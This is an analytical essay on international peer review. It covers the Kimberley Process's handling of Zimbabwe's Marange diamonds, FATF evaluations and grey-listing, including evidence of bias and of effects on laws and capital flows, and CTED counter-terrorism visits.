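He had a point about the diamonds, but not about the violence. The plan required the army to withdraw in phases as investors arrived with their own security, but it did not mention human rights and dropped the idea of a separate investigation. In response, Human Rights Watch asked consumers to boycott Marange stones.

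The plan also set deadlines without saying what would happen if Zimbabwe missed them. An independent audit of the stockpile was due by 1 March 2010 and a follow-up mission by the end of that month. The mission came in August, and the audit still had not happened.

### The monitor and Farai Maguwu

Under the plan, Zimbabwe had to approve the monitor. It rejected Simon Gilbert, a former De Beers official whom the industry and Western governments favoured, and the monitoring group settled on Abbey Chikane, a South African who had been the scheme's first chair. Chikane was well qualified, but a state that can reject its monitor will presumably end up with one it expects to get along with.

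Chikane's job was to check shipments and progress on the plan. On his first visit, in March 2010, he met ministries, mining companies, police, diplomats and the press. He did not meet any Zimbabwean civil society groups, although his terms of reference required him to. After complaints from Western members, he met Maguwu at a hotel in Mutare on 25 May.

The two men have given different accounts of that meeting. Chikane reported that Maguwu had handed him a confidential security document, and that legal advice led him to conclude that having it could be a crime. Chikane passed it to the Zimbabwean authorities, whom he was monitoring, rather than to the organisation that had appointed him. Maguwu has always denied having the document, though former colleagues told Simpson that he did. Police arrested Maguwu in early June and held him until 12 July. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

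Chikane's second report found that Zimbabwe now met the minimum requirements. Critics replied that he had focused on the concessions of two companies, Mbada and Canadile, and that 97% of Marange lay outside them. Both sides could have been right about the places they described, since a fenced mine with cameras and a paper trail may well meet the standard while soldiers run illegal digging a few kilometres away.

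### Supervised exports

When the participants met in Tel Aviv in June 2010, the United States, Canada and Australia refused to let exports resume. Most African countries, India, China and Russia wanted to accept Chikane's report. Maguwu was still in prison, and even the president of the World Diamond Council called for his release.

Zimbabwe also applied pressure. It said it had stockpiled more than two million carats, and President Robert Mugabe and the mines minister, Obert Mpofu, threatened to sell them outside the scheme, according to Mines and Communities. The opposition party that now shared power with Mugabe also asked Western governments to give way, because the country needed the money.

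The participants reached a deal in St Petersburg in July, days after Maguwu's release. Zimbabwe could hold two supervised sales, and in return it would accept an audit, another review mission and a local civil society representative to help monitor the fields. The first sale, of 900,000 carats, took place on 11 August, while the new mission was still in the country, so it did not depend on the mission's findings.

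That mission reported no evidence of recent abuses in the mining areas. Several members told JCK that conditions had improved a good deal, both inside and outside the fenced areas. Civil society members felt that the authorities had obstructed them. Namibia's representative threatened to withdraw his country from the scheme if exports did not go ahead. The team also had to write its report by consensus, so bargaining that had previously started at the Plenary now began among the reviewers.

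Zimbabwe's official exports rose from $28.9 million in 2009 to $320.2 million in 2010. Merket and Weenink attribute the increase to the two auctions, but Crisis Group cites an estimate of only $46 million for the first, and the second was smaller. Either that estimate was much too low or many diamonds were exported outside the auctions. In November, Global Witness (2010) passed on reports that Chikane was back in Zimbabwe certifying Marange stones without the scheme's authorisation.

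### The chair's notice of March 2011

The monitoring group negotiated another agreement that November. It would have let the two companies export, but its "violence clause" would have allowed the scheme to stop the exports if violence broke out again. The text went to all participants, who had a fixed time to object. Israel's Boaz Hirsch, the outgoing chair, counted no objections and declared it ratified on 18 January 2011.

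His successor, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, announced on 4 February that it had not passed because Namibia had objected. JCK reported that nobody could recall receiving Namibia's email. On 19 March Yamba authorised both companies to export "with immediate effect", citing the lack of consensus. The head of the monitoring group replied that without consensus the diamonds could not be traded under the scheme. The US State Department said it would treat them as non-compliant.

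Some of the people JCK spoke to did not know whether the chair or the working group had the final say. De Beers told its customers to be careful, and the World Diamond Council later asked its members to wait until the participants decided. To avoid this confusion, the scheme needed a reliable record of who had objected and a clear rule on what its chair could do alone. The definition of conflict diamonds seems to have played little part.

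### Kinshasa and the verification reports

At the Kinshasa Plenary on 1 November 2011, participants agreed to let compliant Marange mines export. Civil society groups boycotted the meeting, and Global Witness left the scheme the following month. The Plenary appointed two people from outside civil society to verify mines: Chikane and Van Bockstael, the industry expert who had been on the 2007 visit.

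Chikane and Van Bockstael's review of the Diamond Mining Corporation is a fair example of their work. Their *Compliance Verification Report* (2012) describes visits in December 2011 and January 2012. They spent parts of three days at the mine, inspecting the fences, processing plant, vault and security cameras. They also visited the company's sorting house in Harare and the new homes it was building for 114 displaced families, 21 of whom had moved. They declared the operation fully compliant as of 16 January 2012.

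The report is more useful than its glowing tone suggests. It records 427,848 carats of production over four months and describes the typical colours, shapes and sizes of the stones. An inspector could use these details to notice if the mine later declared far more diamonds, or quite different ones. The programme lists no meeting with civil society, however, and the summary covers fences, cameras and housing but not whether the violence that had made Marange notorious had stopped.

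The participants lifted the remaining special measures in November 2012. Zimbabwe exported $741 million of rough diamonds that year. Merket and Weenink describe reports of beatings, torture and killings around Marange for years afterwards, although violence had become less frequent by 2022.

### Who had the better case

Zimbabwe argued from the start that its stones did not meet the definition of conflict diamonds. As the mission began work in 2009, the mining ministry's top official told reporters that conflict diamonds pay for rebel wars and that Zimbabwe had no rebels, according to AFP's *Zimbabwe Denies Marange Diamonds Allegations* (2009). He was right about the definition, but the scheme requires working controls whether or not there is a war, and his point did not explain where 59% of a year's production went. Once the new mines had fences and records, Zimbabwe's supporters had a stronger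 argument, at least for those mines.

They also suspected the West's motives, with some reason. The American cables in Simpson's thesis show that diplomats worried diamond money would rescue ZANU-PF. An American official then wrote much of the report. This gave governments that wanted to dismiss the findings an easy way to do so, even though the wounds and the missing carats were real.

The diamond industry was divided. The World Diamond Council's *Diamond Empowerment* calls Marange a conundrum for the scheme but denies that the scheme was apathetic. The Council's president said the Kinshasa deal had gone a long way towards healing the rifts, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kimberley Process Clears Zimbabwe Diamonds for Export; US Chairmanship Mooted*. Martin Rapaport, the trader who had protested to the Council in 2009, resigned from it and called the scheme a sham.

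Civil society groups said the participants had ignored their own investigators. Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos*, published in June 2010, warned that the scheme would destroy its credibility unless it suspended Zimbabwe or kept Marange diamonds off the market. The charge of ignoring investigators seems too harsh for 2009, because the Plenary accepted the finding of non-compliance and stopped exports of Marange diamonds. The charge is much fairer when applied to the violence, which the mission documented but no later decision addressed.

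### From finding to decision

The consensus rule helped whichever side could accept the outcome of no agreement. In November 2009, Zimbabwe would keep trading if there was no agreement, so its allies only had to refuse suspension. Once the work plan was in force, exports of Marange diamonds stayed blocked without an agreement, so in Tel Aviv the Americans, Canadians and Australians only had to withhold theirs. Yamba's notice tried to return the advantage to Zimbabwe by letting exports continue until the participants agreed on something else.

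Campaigners had asked for an interim suspension mechanism in November 2008. If a mission's finding of serious non-compliance had stopped exports automatically, Zimbabwe would have needed every participant's agreement to resume them, which would have greatly changed the dispute over the 2009 report. Automatic suspension would also have given more power to a ten-person team, which is a concern when one government's official writes much of the report. A second team could check the finding within a few months, while exports were on hold.

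Automatic suspension might not have hurt the officials who profited from smuggling, though. Kabemba (2010), in *The Kimberley Process and the Chiadzwa Diamonds in Zimbabwe*, argues that such officials have little reason to care whether their country can export legally. Automatic suspension also would not have settled what Zimbabwe had to do to have the suspension lifted. Under the existing requirements, the government could have fixed its fences and paperwork and resumed exports without accounting for the people its soldiers killed.

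## Whether powerful states are reviewed as strictly as weak ones

The complaint that peer review goes easy on powerful states can mean three things. Reviewers may give these states better ratings than they deserve. Powerful states may face lighter consequences than weaker states with the same ratings. Or the standard may not cover the problematic things powerful states do, so even a fair reviewer finds no violation. For the FATF, the evidence of lighter consequences is stronger than the evidence of inflated ratings.

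### Littrell's study of 106 evaluations

Littrell (2021), in *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, compared the 106 jurisdictions evaluated in the FATF's fourth round by April 2021. He gave each rating a score of 1, 4, 9 or 16, from best to worst. He then averaged each jurisdiction's scores for technical compliance and for effectiveness, and ranked the jurisdictions on both.

| | Technical compliance rank | Effectiveness rank |
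|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 77 | 4 |
| **New Zealand** | 72 | 6 |
| **Australia** | 81 | 13 |
| **Canada** | 83 | 24 |
| **Cayman Islands** | 4 | 74 |
| **Iceland** | 10 | 78 |
| **Mauritius** | 10 | 82 |
| **Vanuatu** | 9 | 102 |

The United States ranks 77th for its laws and 4th for its results, which Littrell finds difficult to believe. By his scoring, the American ratings from 2016 average 5.3 for laws and 4.9 for results, which are nearly the same. The ranks differ so much because most other countries score far better on laws than on results. So the ranks alone don't show that the assessors were generous to the United States.

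Littrell then tested which features of a country predict its rank. For this he used only 61 countries, 38 with white majorities and 23 with Black majorities, and fitted the following equation:

**effectiveness rank = a + b₁ ln(GDP) + b₂ ln(GDP per head) + b₃ (white ex-colony) + b₄ (small island) + b₅ (technical rank) + b₆ (Black majority) + error**

GDP measures the size of the economy, and "ln" is the natural logarithm, which makes each doubling of GDP count equally. "White ex-colony" means the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. That variable, "small island" and "Black majority" are simple yes-or-no variables. Littrell ran the equation with and without the last of them, and did the same for technical rank, which he then left out of the right-hand side. With all the variables included, he got these estimates:

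| Feature | Effect on technical compliance rank | Effect on effectiveness rank |
|---|---|---|
| **Black majority** | 8 places worse (not significant) | 22 places worse |
| **Small island** | 19 places better (not significant) | 20 places worse |
| **White ex-colony** | 57 places worse | 18 places better (not significant) |

A small island with a Black majority would therefore rank 42 places lower on effectiveness than a white-majority country that was not a small island but had the same income, economic size and technical rank. Littrell sees persuasive evidence of racial bias in the effectiveness ratings, where assessors have more discretion, but not in the technical ratings, where they follow detailed criteria. He also claims a very large bias in favour of the four ex-colonies, but his estimate of that advantage is based on only those four countries and is not statistically significant.

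Littrell concedes that critics could fairly accuse him of "data torture" for fitting up to six variables to 61 countries. The mix of countries also makes it hard to separate the effect of race from those of poverty and island status. Fifteen of the 23 Black-majority countries were poor, with a median income of about $1,300 a head, and the other eight were all small islands.

Littrell worked at the central bank of The Bahamas, a small, majority-Black island state that had left the grey list only in December 2020. His job there gave him an interest in the result, though it doesn't make his figures wrong. He presents the paper as his personal view.

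A rival explanation is that richer states enforce their laws better, since they can pay for specialist prosecutors and modern databases. The equation has no measure of how good a country's courts or police are. GDP per head captures some of this, but only roughly.

Littrell replies that most of the world's dirty money seems to end up in rich countries, and that their banks pay most of the fines. This shows where the problem is largest, but not how well the authorities deal with it. A country can receive the most dirty money and still have the most effective authorities.

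Littrell has better evidence from Findley, Nielson and Sharman, researchers who spent a decade posing as customers of banks and of firms that set up companies. In their tests, OECD countries were the most open to illicit companies and accounts, while small islands with international financial centres were among the most resistant. These results are hard to reconcile with effectiveness ranks that put many small islands near the bottom, but the tests cover only part of what the FATF assesses. The FATF ought to explain the pattern Littrell found, although he hasn't shown that its assessors caused it.

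### The United States in 2016 and 2026

The FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. Two regional bodies, the APG and its Caribbean counterpart, took part (FATF, 2026). The assessors visited from 9 to 27 March, and the Plenary adopted the report in October. Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026) quotes the report's main findings, which can be compared with those in the FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016).

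| | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes rated high or substantial** | 8 | 9 |
| **Outcomes rated moderate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Outcomes rated low** | 1: ownership transparency | 2: ownership transparency; supervision and safeguards in non-financial businesses |
| **Recommendations rated compliant or largely compliant** | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| **Recommendation 24, on company ownership** | Non-compliant | Partially compliant |

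The assessors called the American system "mature and highly capable". They praised its financial intelligence, law enforcement, asset recovery, sanctions and core supervision of the financial sector. But lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies still lack comprehensive duties to guard against money laundering. In 2016 the FATF did not yet rate supervision of these businesses separately from that of the financial sector, so strong bank supervision partly hid this gap.

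The low rating for ownership transparency follows a sharp change of policy. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to tell FinCEN, a Treasury agency, who really owned them. Reporting began in January 2024, and two months later the FATF raised the country's rating on Recommendation 24 from non-compliant to largely compliant, according to its report *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). In March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies and American owners, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters*, a fact sheet by the campaign group FACT Coalition, puts the share of companies exempted at 99.98%.

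The rule was originally meant to cover 32 million companies. As Pycraft reports, the assessors estimated that the narrower version would cover about 11,667 foreign companies a year. They concluded that the United States "did not demonstrate" that the narrower version suited its risks, so they held it to the same burden of proof as any other country. They accepted that investigators can identify owners in complex cases, but found that scattered records and slow access prevent a systematic search. The priority actions include removing the exemption for American owners.

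The evaluation of the United States looks strict, at least where the country is weakest. The United States received two low effectiveness ratings, while none of the first seven countries evaluated under the new methodology received any. A separate OECD review in June similarly found the country only partially compliant on ownership information (Pinner, 2026, *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency*).

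The nine good ratings are harder to judge. The FACT Coalition wrote in May 2026 that experts saw enforcement of financial crime laws decline sharply, yet the assessors listed law enforcement among the country's strengths. Both could be right if a long record of successful cases outweighed the recent decline. Outsiders can't tell whether the assessors first proposed lower ratings, because the drafts are confidential.

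The timing also favoured the United States. Its public rating on Recommendation 24 remained largely compliant for about 20 months after FinCEN exempted nearly all the companies concerned. In August 2026, after the visit but before the Plenary, FinCEN made the exemption permanent, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has collected about Americans. The report mentions the rule and the planned deletion in a footnote, but its ratings reflect the position in March. Any country could benefit from a gap between evaluations, but members might not have waited as patiently if an offshore centre had abandoned its register.

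### The United Kingdom's marks in 2018

The United Kingdom may be a better example of a generous rating. In 2018 the FATF rated it high or substantial on eight of the 11 outcomes, including substantial for ownership transparency. At the time, the British company registrar accepted the names of owners without routinely checking them, and Parliament didn't give it wide powers to check them until 2023. Littrell quotes Riccardi, who studied company ownership across Europe and placed the United Kingdom among the countries with the most opaque corporate structures. Riccardi argued that such countries still scored fairly well with the FATF because they had good formal rules.

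Britain's "substantial" rating seems at least one step too high. The rating is supposed to reflect whether authorities can get accurate information in practice, and an unchecked register is weak evidence of that. In the assessors' defence, Britain already had a public register of owners when many countries had none, and investigators could start from it. The FATF also tightened Recommendation 24 in 2022, so Singapore's unverified entries were judged against a stricter standard in 2026 than Britain's were in 2018.

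### Lighter consequences for the same faults

The two low ratings put the United States in enhanced follow-up, with three years to complete its priority actions. Enhanced follow-up can be confused with "increased monitoring", the FATF's official name for its grey list. Haberler's *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor* (2026) reported in Turkish that the United States was under increased monitoring, but the country is not on the grey list.

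It was far from the thresholds for referral to the group that manages the list, because it had only two low outcomes, no moderate ones and ten weak technical ratings. The same formula applies to every country, but it catches those that are mediocre at almost everything and misses those with one or two very large gaps, which rich countries are more likely to have.

Some governments tried to change this during a review of the FATF's procedures that began in 2019. Under their proposal, a single low outcome would have led to referral, and a country that failed to correct the problem within a year could have gone on the grey list. The rule would at first have applied only to the FATF's own members. The United States would have met the threshold for referral in 2016 and again in 2026.

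The United Kingdom and several regional bodies supported the idea, according to people familiar with the talks, but other FATF members blocked it. Giles Thomson, who then led the British delegation, had complained that some fairly large countries did not regulate all their non-financial businesses and that the FATF had no real way to make them. Thomson became the FATF's President in July 2026 (FATF, 2026).

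A second proposal also failed. It would have added the two Recommendations on the ownership of companies and trusts to the six core ones, which carry extra weight in referrals. Some delegations argued that a longer list would dilute the core, which is a reasonable objection. But people familiar with the talks also described opposition from FATF members that the change would have affected. At least some of these people wanted reform, so their account may be unfair to the opponents. Even so, this is the clearest evidence of unequal treatment in the FATF, because governments helped to decide which of their own failings would carry extra weight.

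FATF membership does not fully protect a country from grey-listing. Littrell found no FATF member among the 19 jurisdictions on the grey list in early 2021, but the FATF added Türkiye that October and South Africa in February 2023. Both belong to the FATF and the G20 group of large economies. Türkiye left the list in June 2024 and South Africa in October 2025, as Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Concludes Fourth Plenary Under Mexican Presidency* (2025) reports. Still, the FATF has never put a G7 country on the list.

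Powerful members can also start the grey-listing process against other states. The FATF grey-listed Pakistan in 2018 at the request of the United States. As of early 2023, this was the only case that had begun with a nomination rather than poor ratings.

Even if the FATF treated all states equally, a poor evaluation would hurt weak states more, because banks do most of the enforcing. A large international bank can drop customers in a small, poor country, but it can hardly stop dealing in dollars, the main reserve currency. The FACT Coalition warned that a poor evaluation could bring the United States higher compliance costs and closer checks on transactions, but any such effects would probably be small.

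### CTED and the permanent members

The five permanent members of the Security Council have more ways to escape strict review by CTED than other states. Any government can refuse a visit, but the permanent members also have permanent seats on the Counter-Terrorism Committee. There they can object to their own place on the list of visits, or hold out for softer wording if a visit goes ahead. Elected members of the Council can do the same, but only during their two-year terms.

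Establishing whether the five use these powers is much harder. Outsiders would need to compare the findings from a visit to one of them with those for weaker states, but by November 2021 none of the five had authorised full publication of a visit report.

### What the standards leave out

The FATF's standard covers the main American weaknesses. But no outcome measures how much dirty money a country attracts, so a financial centre can earn good marks for its many investigations while remaining a popular place to hide money. Littrell asks whether the effectiveness ratings measure effectiveness or only how much a country resembles the United States. That goes too far, since the United States itself received a low rating for ownership transparency. More practically, he suggests giving poor countries a simpler set of technical requirements.

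The omission in the Kimberley Process's standard is much more obvious. Russia mines more rough diamonds by volume than any other country, and the Russian state owns a large share of Alrosa, which produces most of them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine and several Western governments wanted participants to discuss whether diamonds were helping to fund the war. At a meeting in Botswana that June, Russia, Belarus, the Central African Republic, Kyrgyzstan and Mali opposed putting the subject on the agenda. Participants have not agreed on any action against Russian diamonds since.

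The scheme's definition of conflict diamonds supported Russia's position, because it covers only diamonds that fund rebel wars and not those that fund a government's invasion of its neighbour. A review team could visit every Russian mine, find all the paperwork in order and correctly report that Russia meets the minimum requirements.

Zimbabwe relied on the same definition in 2009, so the definition protects weak governments as well as strong ones. But reviewers could also fault Zimbabwe for its missing diamonds. They have no comparable reason to stop diamonds from a state with orderly records, however its army uses the money.

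The G7 and the European Union eventually acted outside the Kimberley scheme and began banning imports of Russian diamonds in January 2024. The ban matters because their consumers buy most of the world's diamond jewellery. Russia can still export diamonds with valid Kimberley certificates to countries that did not join the ban.

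## Whether reviews change national laws and enforcement

A review, or the penalty after a bad one, can lead to new laws, better enforcement, less of the crime or violence that the standard targets, or economic harm to the country. For the FATF, the evidence is strong on new laws, fairly strong on economic harm, and much weaker on enforcement. Researchers have not shown that the FATF's work reduces money laundering.

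### Why cause is hard to show

Nearly every country belongs to the FATF's network, so researchers have no large group of unreviewed countries for comparison. They usually compare grey-listed countries with unlisted ones, so they learn more about the list than about the evaluation that comes before it.

Listed countries also differ from others before they are listed. They tend to be poorer, and the FATF lists them because their systems are weak. Bad courts or a civil conflict could drive investors away even without a list. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) also find that countries with civil-law systems, which rely heavily on written codes, appear to comply better with money-laundering rules. A researcher who ignored this could credit a review for a difference that existed long before it.

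Timing also makes the effect of reviews hard to measure. A prudent government passes its overdue laws before the assessors arrive, so a study that starts when the report comes out would miss them. Investors can move early as well. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) found that money flowing out of countries surged a few quarters before the FATF announced their listing. Researchers who miss such early moves can underestimate the list's effect, and they can overestimate its harm if they blame it for problems a country already had.

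### New laws

In 2001, Resolution 1373 ordered every UN member to criminalise terrorist financing. Morse, a political scientist, said in a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* that many governments passed laws soon afterwards, but that these had large gaps and only about 20 countries had strong ones by 2009. The FATF began its present listing system in February 2010. About six years later, more than 100 countries had strong laws.

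In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse argues that the list caused much of this increase. She used a Cox model, a method that medical researchers often use to study how long patients survive. Here it estimates how quickly countries without a law adopt one:

**rate of adoption = baseline rate × exp(b₁ × listed + b₂ × eligible for listing + other factors)**

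"Listed" and "eligible" are yes-or-no variables, and exp(b₁) is the factor by which listing multiplies the rate. A value of 1 would mean no effect. The value ranges from about 6 to 10 in the versions reported in the appendix to Morse's article. The largest sample covers 137 countries, 74 of which passed such a law during the study. The effect was generally larger in countries whose banks did more business abroad.

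In her talk, Morse put the chance of having a strong law after 60 months at about 25% for an unlisted country and close to 100% for a listed one. If listed countries adopted such laws at eight times the rate of unlisted ones, about 90% would have one by then (1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90).

Listed countries may have differed from unlisted ones before they were listed. To try to account for this, Morse matched 12 listed countries with 12 unlisted ones that had about the same estimated chance of being listed. But the match is rough, because on four of the six features she used, including state capacity and the amount of credit to private business, the matched groups were further apart on average than the unmatched ones.

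Other facts make selection a less convincing explanation. None of the listed countries had a strong law in 2009, while about 20% of the never-listed countries did, so the listed countries started behind and overtook the others. Some unlisted countries probably also legislated to stay off the list. The study counts them as having acted without being listed, which makes the estimated effect too small. The FATF also usually wouldn't remove a country from the list until it had fixed the main faults, so governments had a clear reason to pass this particular law.

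### Peer pressure without the list

Morse's model also partly tests whether peer pressure works on its own. Some countries had ratings bad enough to be eligible for the list but were not on it. They had been evaluated and had to answer to other governments, but banks had received no public warning about them. If embarrassment in front of peers were enough, these countries should have legislated faster than countries with better ratings.

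Eligibility did not noticeably speed up adoption. In the appendix's models, it multiplied the rate of adoption by between 0.8 and 1.2, and none of these estimates is statistically significant. The estimates are also imprecise, so peer pressure could have had a moderate effect that the models did not detect. But an effect anywhere near as large as that of listing is very unlikely.

The slow progress before 2010 supports this reading. The FATF was already evaluating countries, the Counter-Terrorism Committee was collecting reports, and the duty was legally binding, yet few governments passed strong laws. Morse also notes that Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, adopted comprehensive laws more slowly than some listed countries.

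The FATF could put harsher pressure on its own members by threatening to suspend them. It did this to Türkiye, which was on the list from 2010 to 2014 and was slow to act, and Türkiye eventually changed its law. Because Türkiye faced both the listing and the threat of suspension, we can't tell from this case which one worked. The case does suggest that a listing is not always enough to move a large economy.

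### The cost to listed countries

Morse attributes the new laws to the money a country loses when it is listed. Banks must check risky customers more closely, and many use the FATF's list to help decide which countries are risky. The extra checks can cost more than the business is worth, so a bank may close a customer's account even though no rule requires it to. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) cites a British-based bank's estimate that such checks could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of an account it kept for a foreign bank. The account would otherwise cost no more than £2,400.

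Local banks then have a reason to lobby for stricter regulation they would normally resist. In the Philippines, according to Morse, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pressed for reform.

Estimates of the cost vary. Kida and Paetzold summarise earlier research that found little cost. Kudrle looked at 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 and found no systematic effect on bank flows. Balakina and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for money entering 126 countries, though they used annual data, which can hide a sharp drop that lasts a few months.

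Morse found a much larger effect, with foreign banks' lending to listed countries dropping by about 15 to 16%. To check whether lending to those countries was already falling, she ran the same test on data from 2006 to 2008, as if the later listings had taken place then, and found no significant fall.

But her estimate depends heavily on the sample and on which other factors the model includes. A version in the appendix that accounts for each country's trade balance implies a fall of 23 to 25%. Her main regression left out many countries because they lacked economic data. Including them raises the number of quarterly observations from 656 to 2,680 and shrinks the estimated fall to about 2%, which is not statistically significant.

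Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, tried to settle the dispute with two methods. One uses machine learning to choose among a large number of economic factors that might also explain a change in capital flows. The other compares flows just before and just after the FATF publishes its decision. A country's courts or tax system seldom change overnight, so a sudden drop at that point probably comes from the listing. (An election or a currency crisis in the same quarter could still mislead the researchers.)

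| | Data | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| **Collin and colleagues** | Monthly counts of payments over SWIFT, the banks' messaging network, 2004 to mid-2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received; no consistent change in payments sent |
| **Kida and Paetzold** | 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows lower by 7.6% of GDP |
| **Lagarda and Verastegui** | 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, 2000–2024 | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

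The two estimates of lost capital inflows look more alarming than they are because both are percentages of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, Kida and Paetzold's estimate implies a loss of $760 million in inflows per quarter, while Lagarda and Verastegui's implies $130 million to $260 million. The newer, smaller estimate seems the better guide because it uses more recent data and Lagarda and Verastegui got a similar result (1.2 to 1.4 percentage points) from the sudden change at publication.

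Some of the missing money may still arrive by other routes. Kida and Paetzold checked the part of the balance of payments that official records can't explain and found only a slight rise when a country was listed, too small to account for the whole drop. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their data miss informal transfers and digital currencies. If honest customers switch to these channels because banks turn them away, the authorities can see less of the country's money than before the listing.

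The harm also outlasts the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that removal from the list reversed only 40 to 70% of the drop. Once a foreign bank has closed an account, reopening it takes time and money. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries that trade a lot. The four countries that left the list in October 2026 may therefore recover quite differently, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo is probably at greater risk of lasting losses than Monaco.

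The evidence as a whole points to a moderate loss of inflows, mostly in poorer countries. Collin and colleagues found only limited evidence that the harm spread to trade. This is compatible with the large effect on laws that Morse found, because governments decide whether to legislate based on the losses they fear, such as foreign banks leaving, whether or not those losses would actually occur.

### Better enforcement

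FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) drew on evaluations of 120 countries. By the FATF's overall measure, countries had satisfactory laws and regulations for 76% of its requirements, up from 36% in 2012. The FATF credits its own evaluations and follow-up for the improvement. The report has no comparison group, but Morse's findings make the claim plausible at least for laws on terrorist financing.

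Progress on results was much slower:

| What the FATF assessed | Share of countries with good results |
|---|---|
| **Understanding and responding to risk, FATF members** | More than 80% |
| **Understanding and responding to risk, other countries** | 19% |
| **Supervising banks and other businesses** | 10% |
| **Keeping company and trust ownership transparent** | 9% |
| **Preventing laundering in private businesses** | 3% |

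The clearest comparison between laws and results is on ownership, where the FATF rated both. About 52% of countries had adequate laws, nearly six times the share with good results. The report describes many countries as taking a "tick box" approach. The FATF also found that most countries rarely investigated or prosecuted money laundering, and that authorities recovered only a tiny fraction of criminals' profits.

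Part of the gap comes from how the FATF updates its ratings. It changes a country's ratings for laws when a follow-up report shows improvement, but effectiveness ratings stay the same until the next full evaluation. A country that passed a law and hired 50 investigators after its evaluation would have received credit only for the law. The true gap in 2022 was therefore probably smaller than the recorded one between 52% and 9%, though it would take a great deal of unrecorded progress to close it.

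Evidence from outside the FATF also suggests that laws have improved more than practice has. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96% of states are compliant or largely compliant on making money laundering a crime. Yet leaked documents showed that Swiss bankers at HSBC had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities.

In the *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2022), FATF governments acknowledged that effectiveness "has not yet been achieved across all countries" and promised to correct the serious faults in their own laws. The United States has made little overall progress on that promise, with no more good ratings for its laws in 2026 than in 2016.

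MONEYVAL, Europe's regional body, reported similar results. According to Csúri, the 34 jurisdictions it monitored were moderately effective on average at the end of 2021 and particularly weak in financial supervision. Their median level of compliance was also below the satisfactory threshold, so even their laws still needed improvement.

It is too early to say whether results have improved since 2022, because only a few countries have been evaluated under the new methodology. Their ratings for laws are also hard to compare with older ones, since newer evaluations use updated standards, as the FATF notes.

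Countries sometimes improve enforcement after a bad review. Bulgaria's automated system for suspicious transaction reports corrected exactly the weakness its assessors had criticised, which suggests the review helped. But Germany's surge in such reports suggests that a review can also increase activity without making anyone better at catching criminals.

Laws may be the easiest thing for outside pressure to change. A government can copy much of a statute from another country and pass it within months. Training prosecutors to trace money across several countries takes years, and a new government can cut their budget without repealing anything.

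### Less crime and terrorism

Terrorism is easier to study than money laundering because researchers can count attacks and casualties. Davis (2024), in *Measuring the Impact of Counter-Terrorism Financing Legislation on Terrorist Activity*, found fewer attacks, deaths and injuries in countries that had taken steps against terrorist financing. She used the date a country adopted the international convention on the subject as a stand-in for the date of its law. This is a rough stand-in because a country can join a treaty well before it has a working law. Governments that join may also be spending more on police and intelligence.

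Her research on the FATF's lists was less encouraging. In *Greylisted and Red Flags*, published by Insight Threat Intel in 2025, she looked for an effect three years after listing, to give reforms time to work. Terrorism was still increasing in the listed countries, a statistically significant result in seven of her eight models. She calls the findings preliminary and does not conclude that the FATF should give up its lists.

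These results don't necessarily conflict. Laws against terrorist financing may help a little in most countries, while the FATF tends to list countries where violence is already hard to control. A country with a growing insurgency could carry out every reform the FATF asked for and still suffer more attacks. Davis's models include factors such as autocracy and the quality of regulation, but these can't fully account for how a war develops. Morse also found fewer and less deadly attacks in countries with comprehensive laws, but she warns that this is only a correlation.

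Financial controls also have limits. Morse cites an estimate that the September 2001 attacks cost $300,000 to $500,000, most of which moved through ordinary bank transfers that nobody flagged as suspicious. Banks are even less likely to notice payments for a cheaper attack, such as one that uses a hired van.

Researchers have no reliable baseline for how much money is laundered, so they can't tell whether the amount has risen or fallen. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their estimates do not measure it. A fall in payments to a listed country could mean less dirty money, less honest trade or both. According to Morse, the FATF's president hoped to focus more on how much criminal property countries seize. That would be more informative than counting laws, though seizures could rise because of better policing or more crime.

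### Diamonds and CTED visits

The decline in conflict finance is hard to attribute to the Kimberley Process. The civil wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, which had made conflict diamonds notorious, both ended in 2002, the year before certification began. The trade that paid for those wars would have shrunk even without certification.

In individual cases, the Kimberley Process has had more effect on official trade than on smuggling or violence. Smuggling continued after the scheme suspended the Central African Republic, and abuses continued around Marange after some mines there had met the scheme's standard.

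Smillie saw little improvement in the weak controls of Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sierra Leone, where the scheme relied on recommendations alone. He was a critic of the scheme, and all three countries had recently had wars, so another observer might have expected less of them. But his account fits the FATF evidence that reviews without penalties seldom produce quick results.

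CTED's claims of success rest largely on its own account and on updates from the states it visits. Its 2006 visit to Paraguay looks successful because the government later reported a bill against terrorism and its financing. But the FATF still put Paraguay on its list in 2010 and did not remove it until 2012, according to the appendix to Morse's article. This doesn't prove that the visit failed, since the FATF may have had other complaints, but any reform after 2010 could be due more to the list than to CTED.

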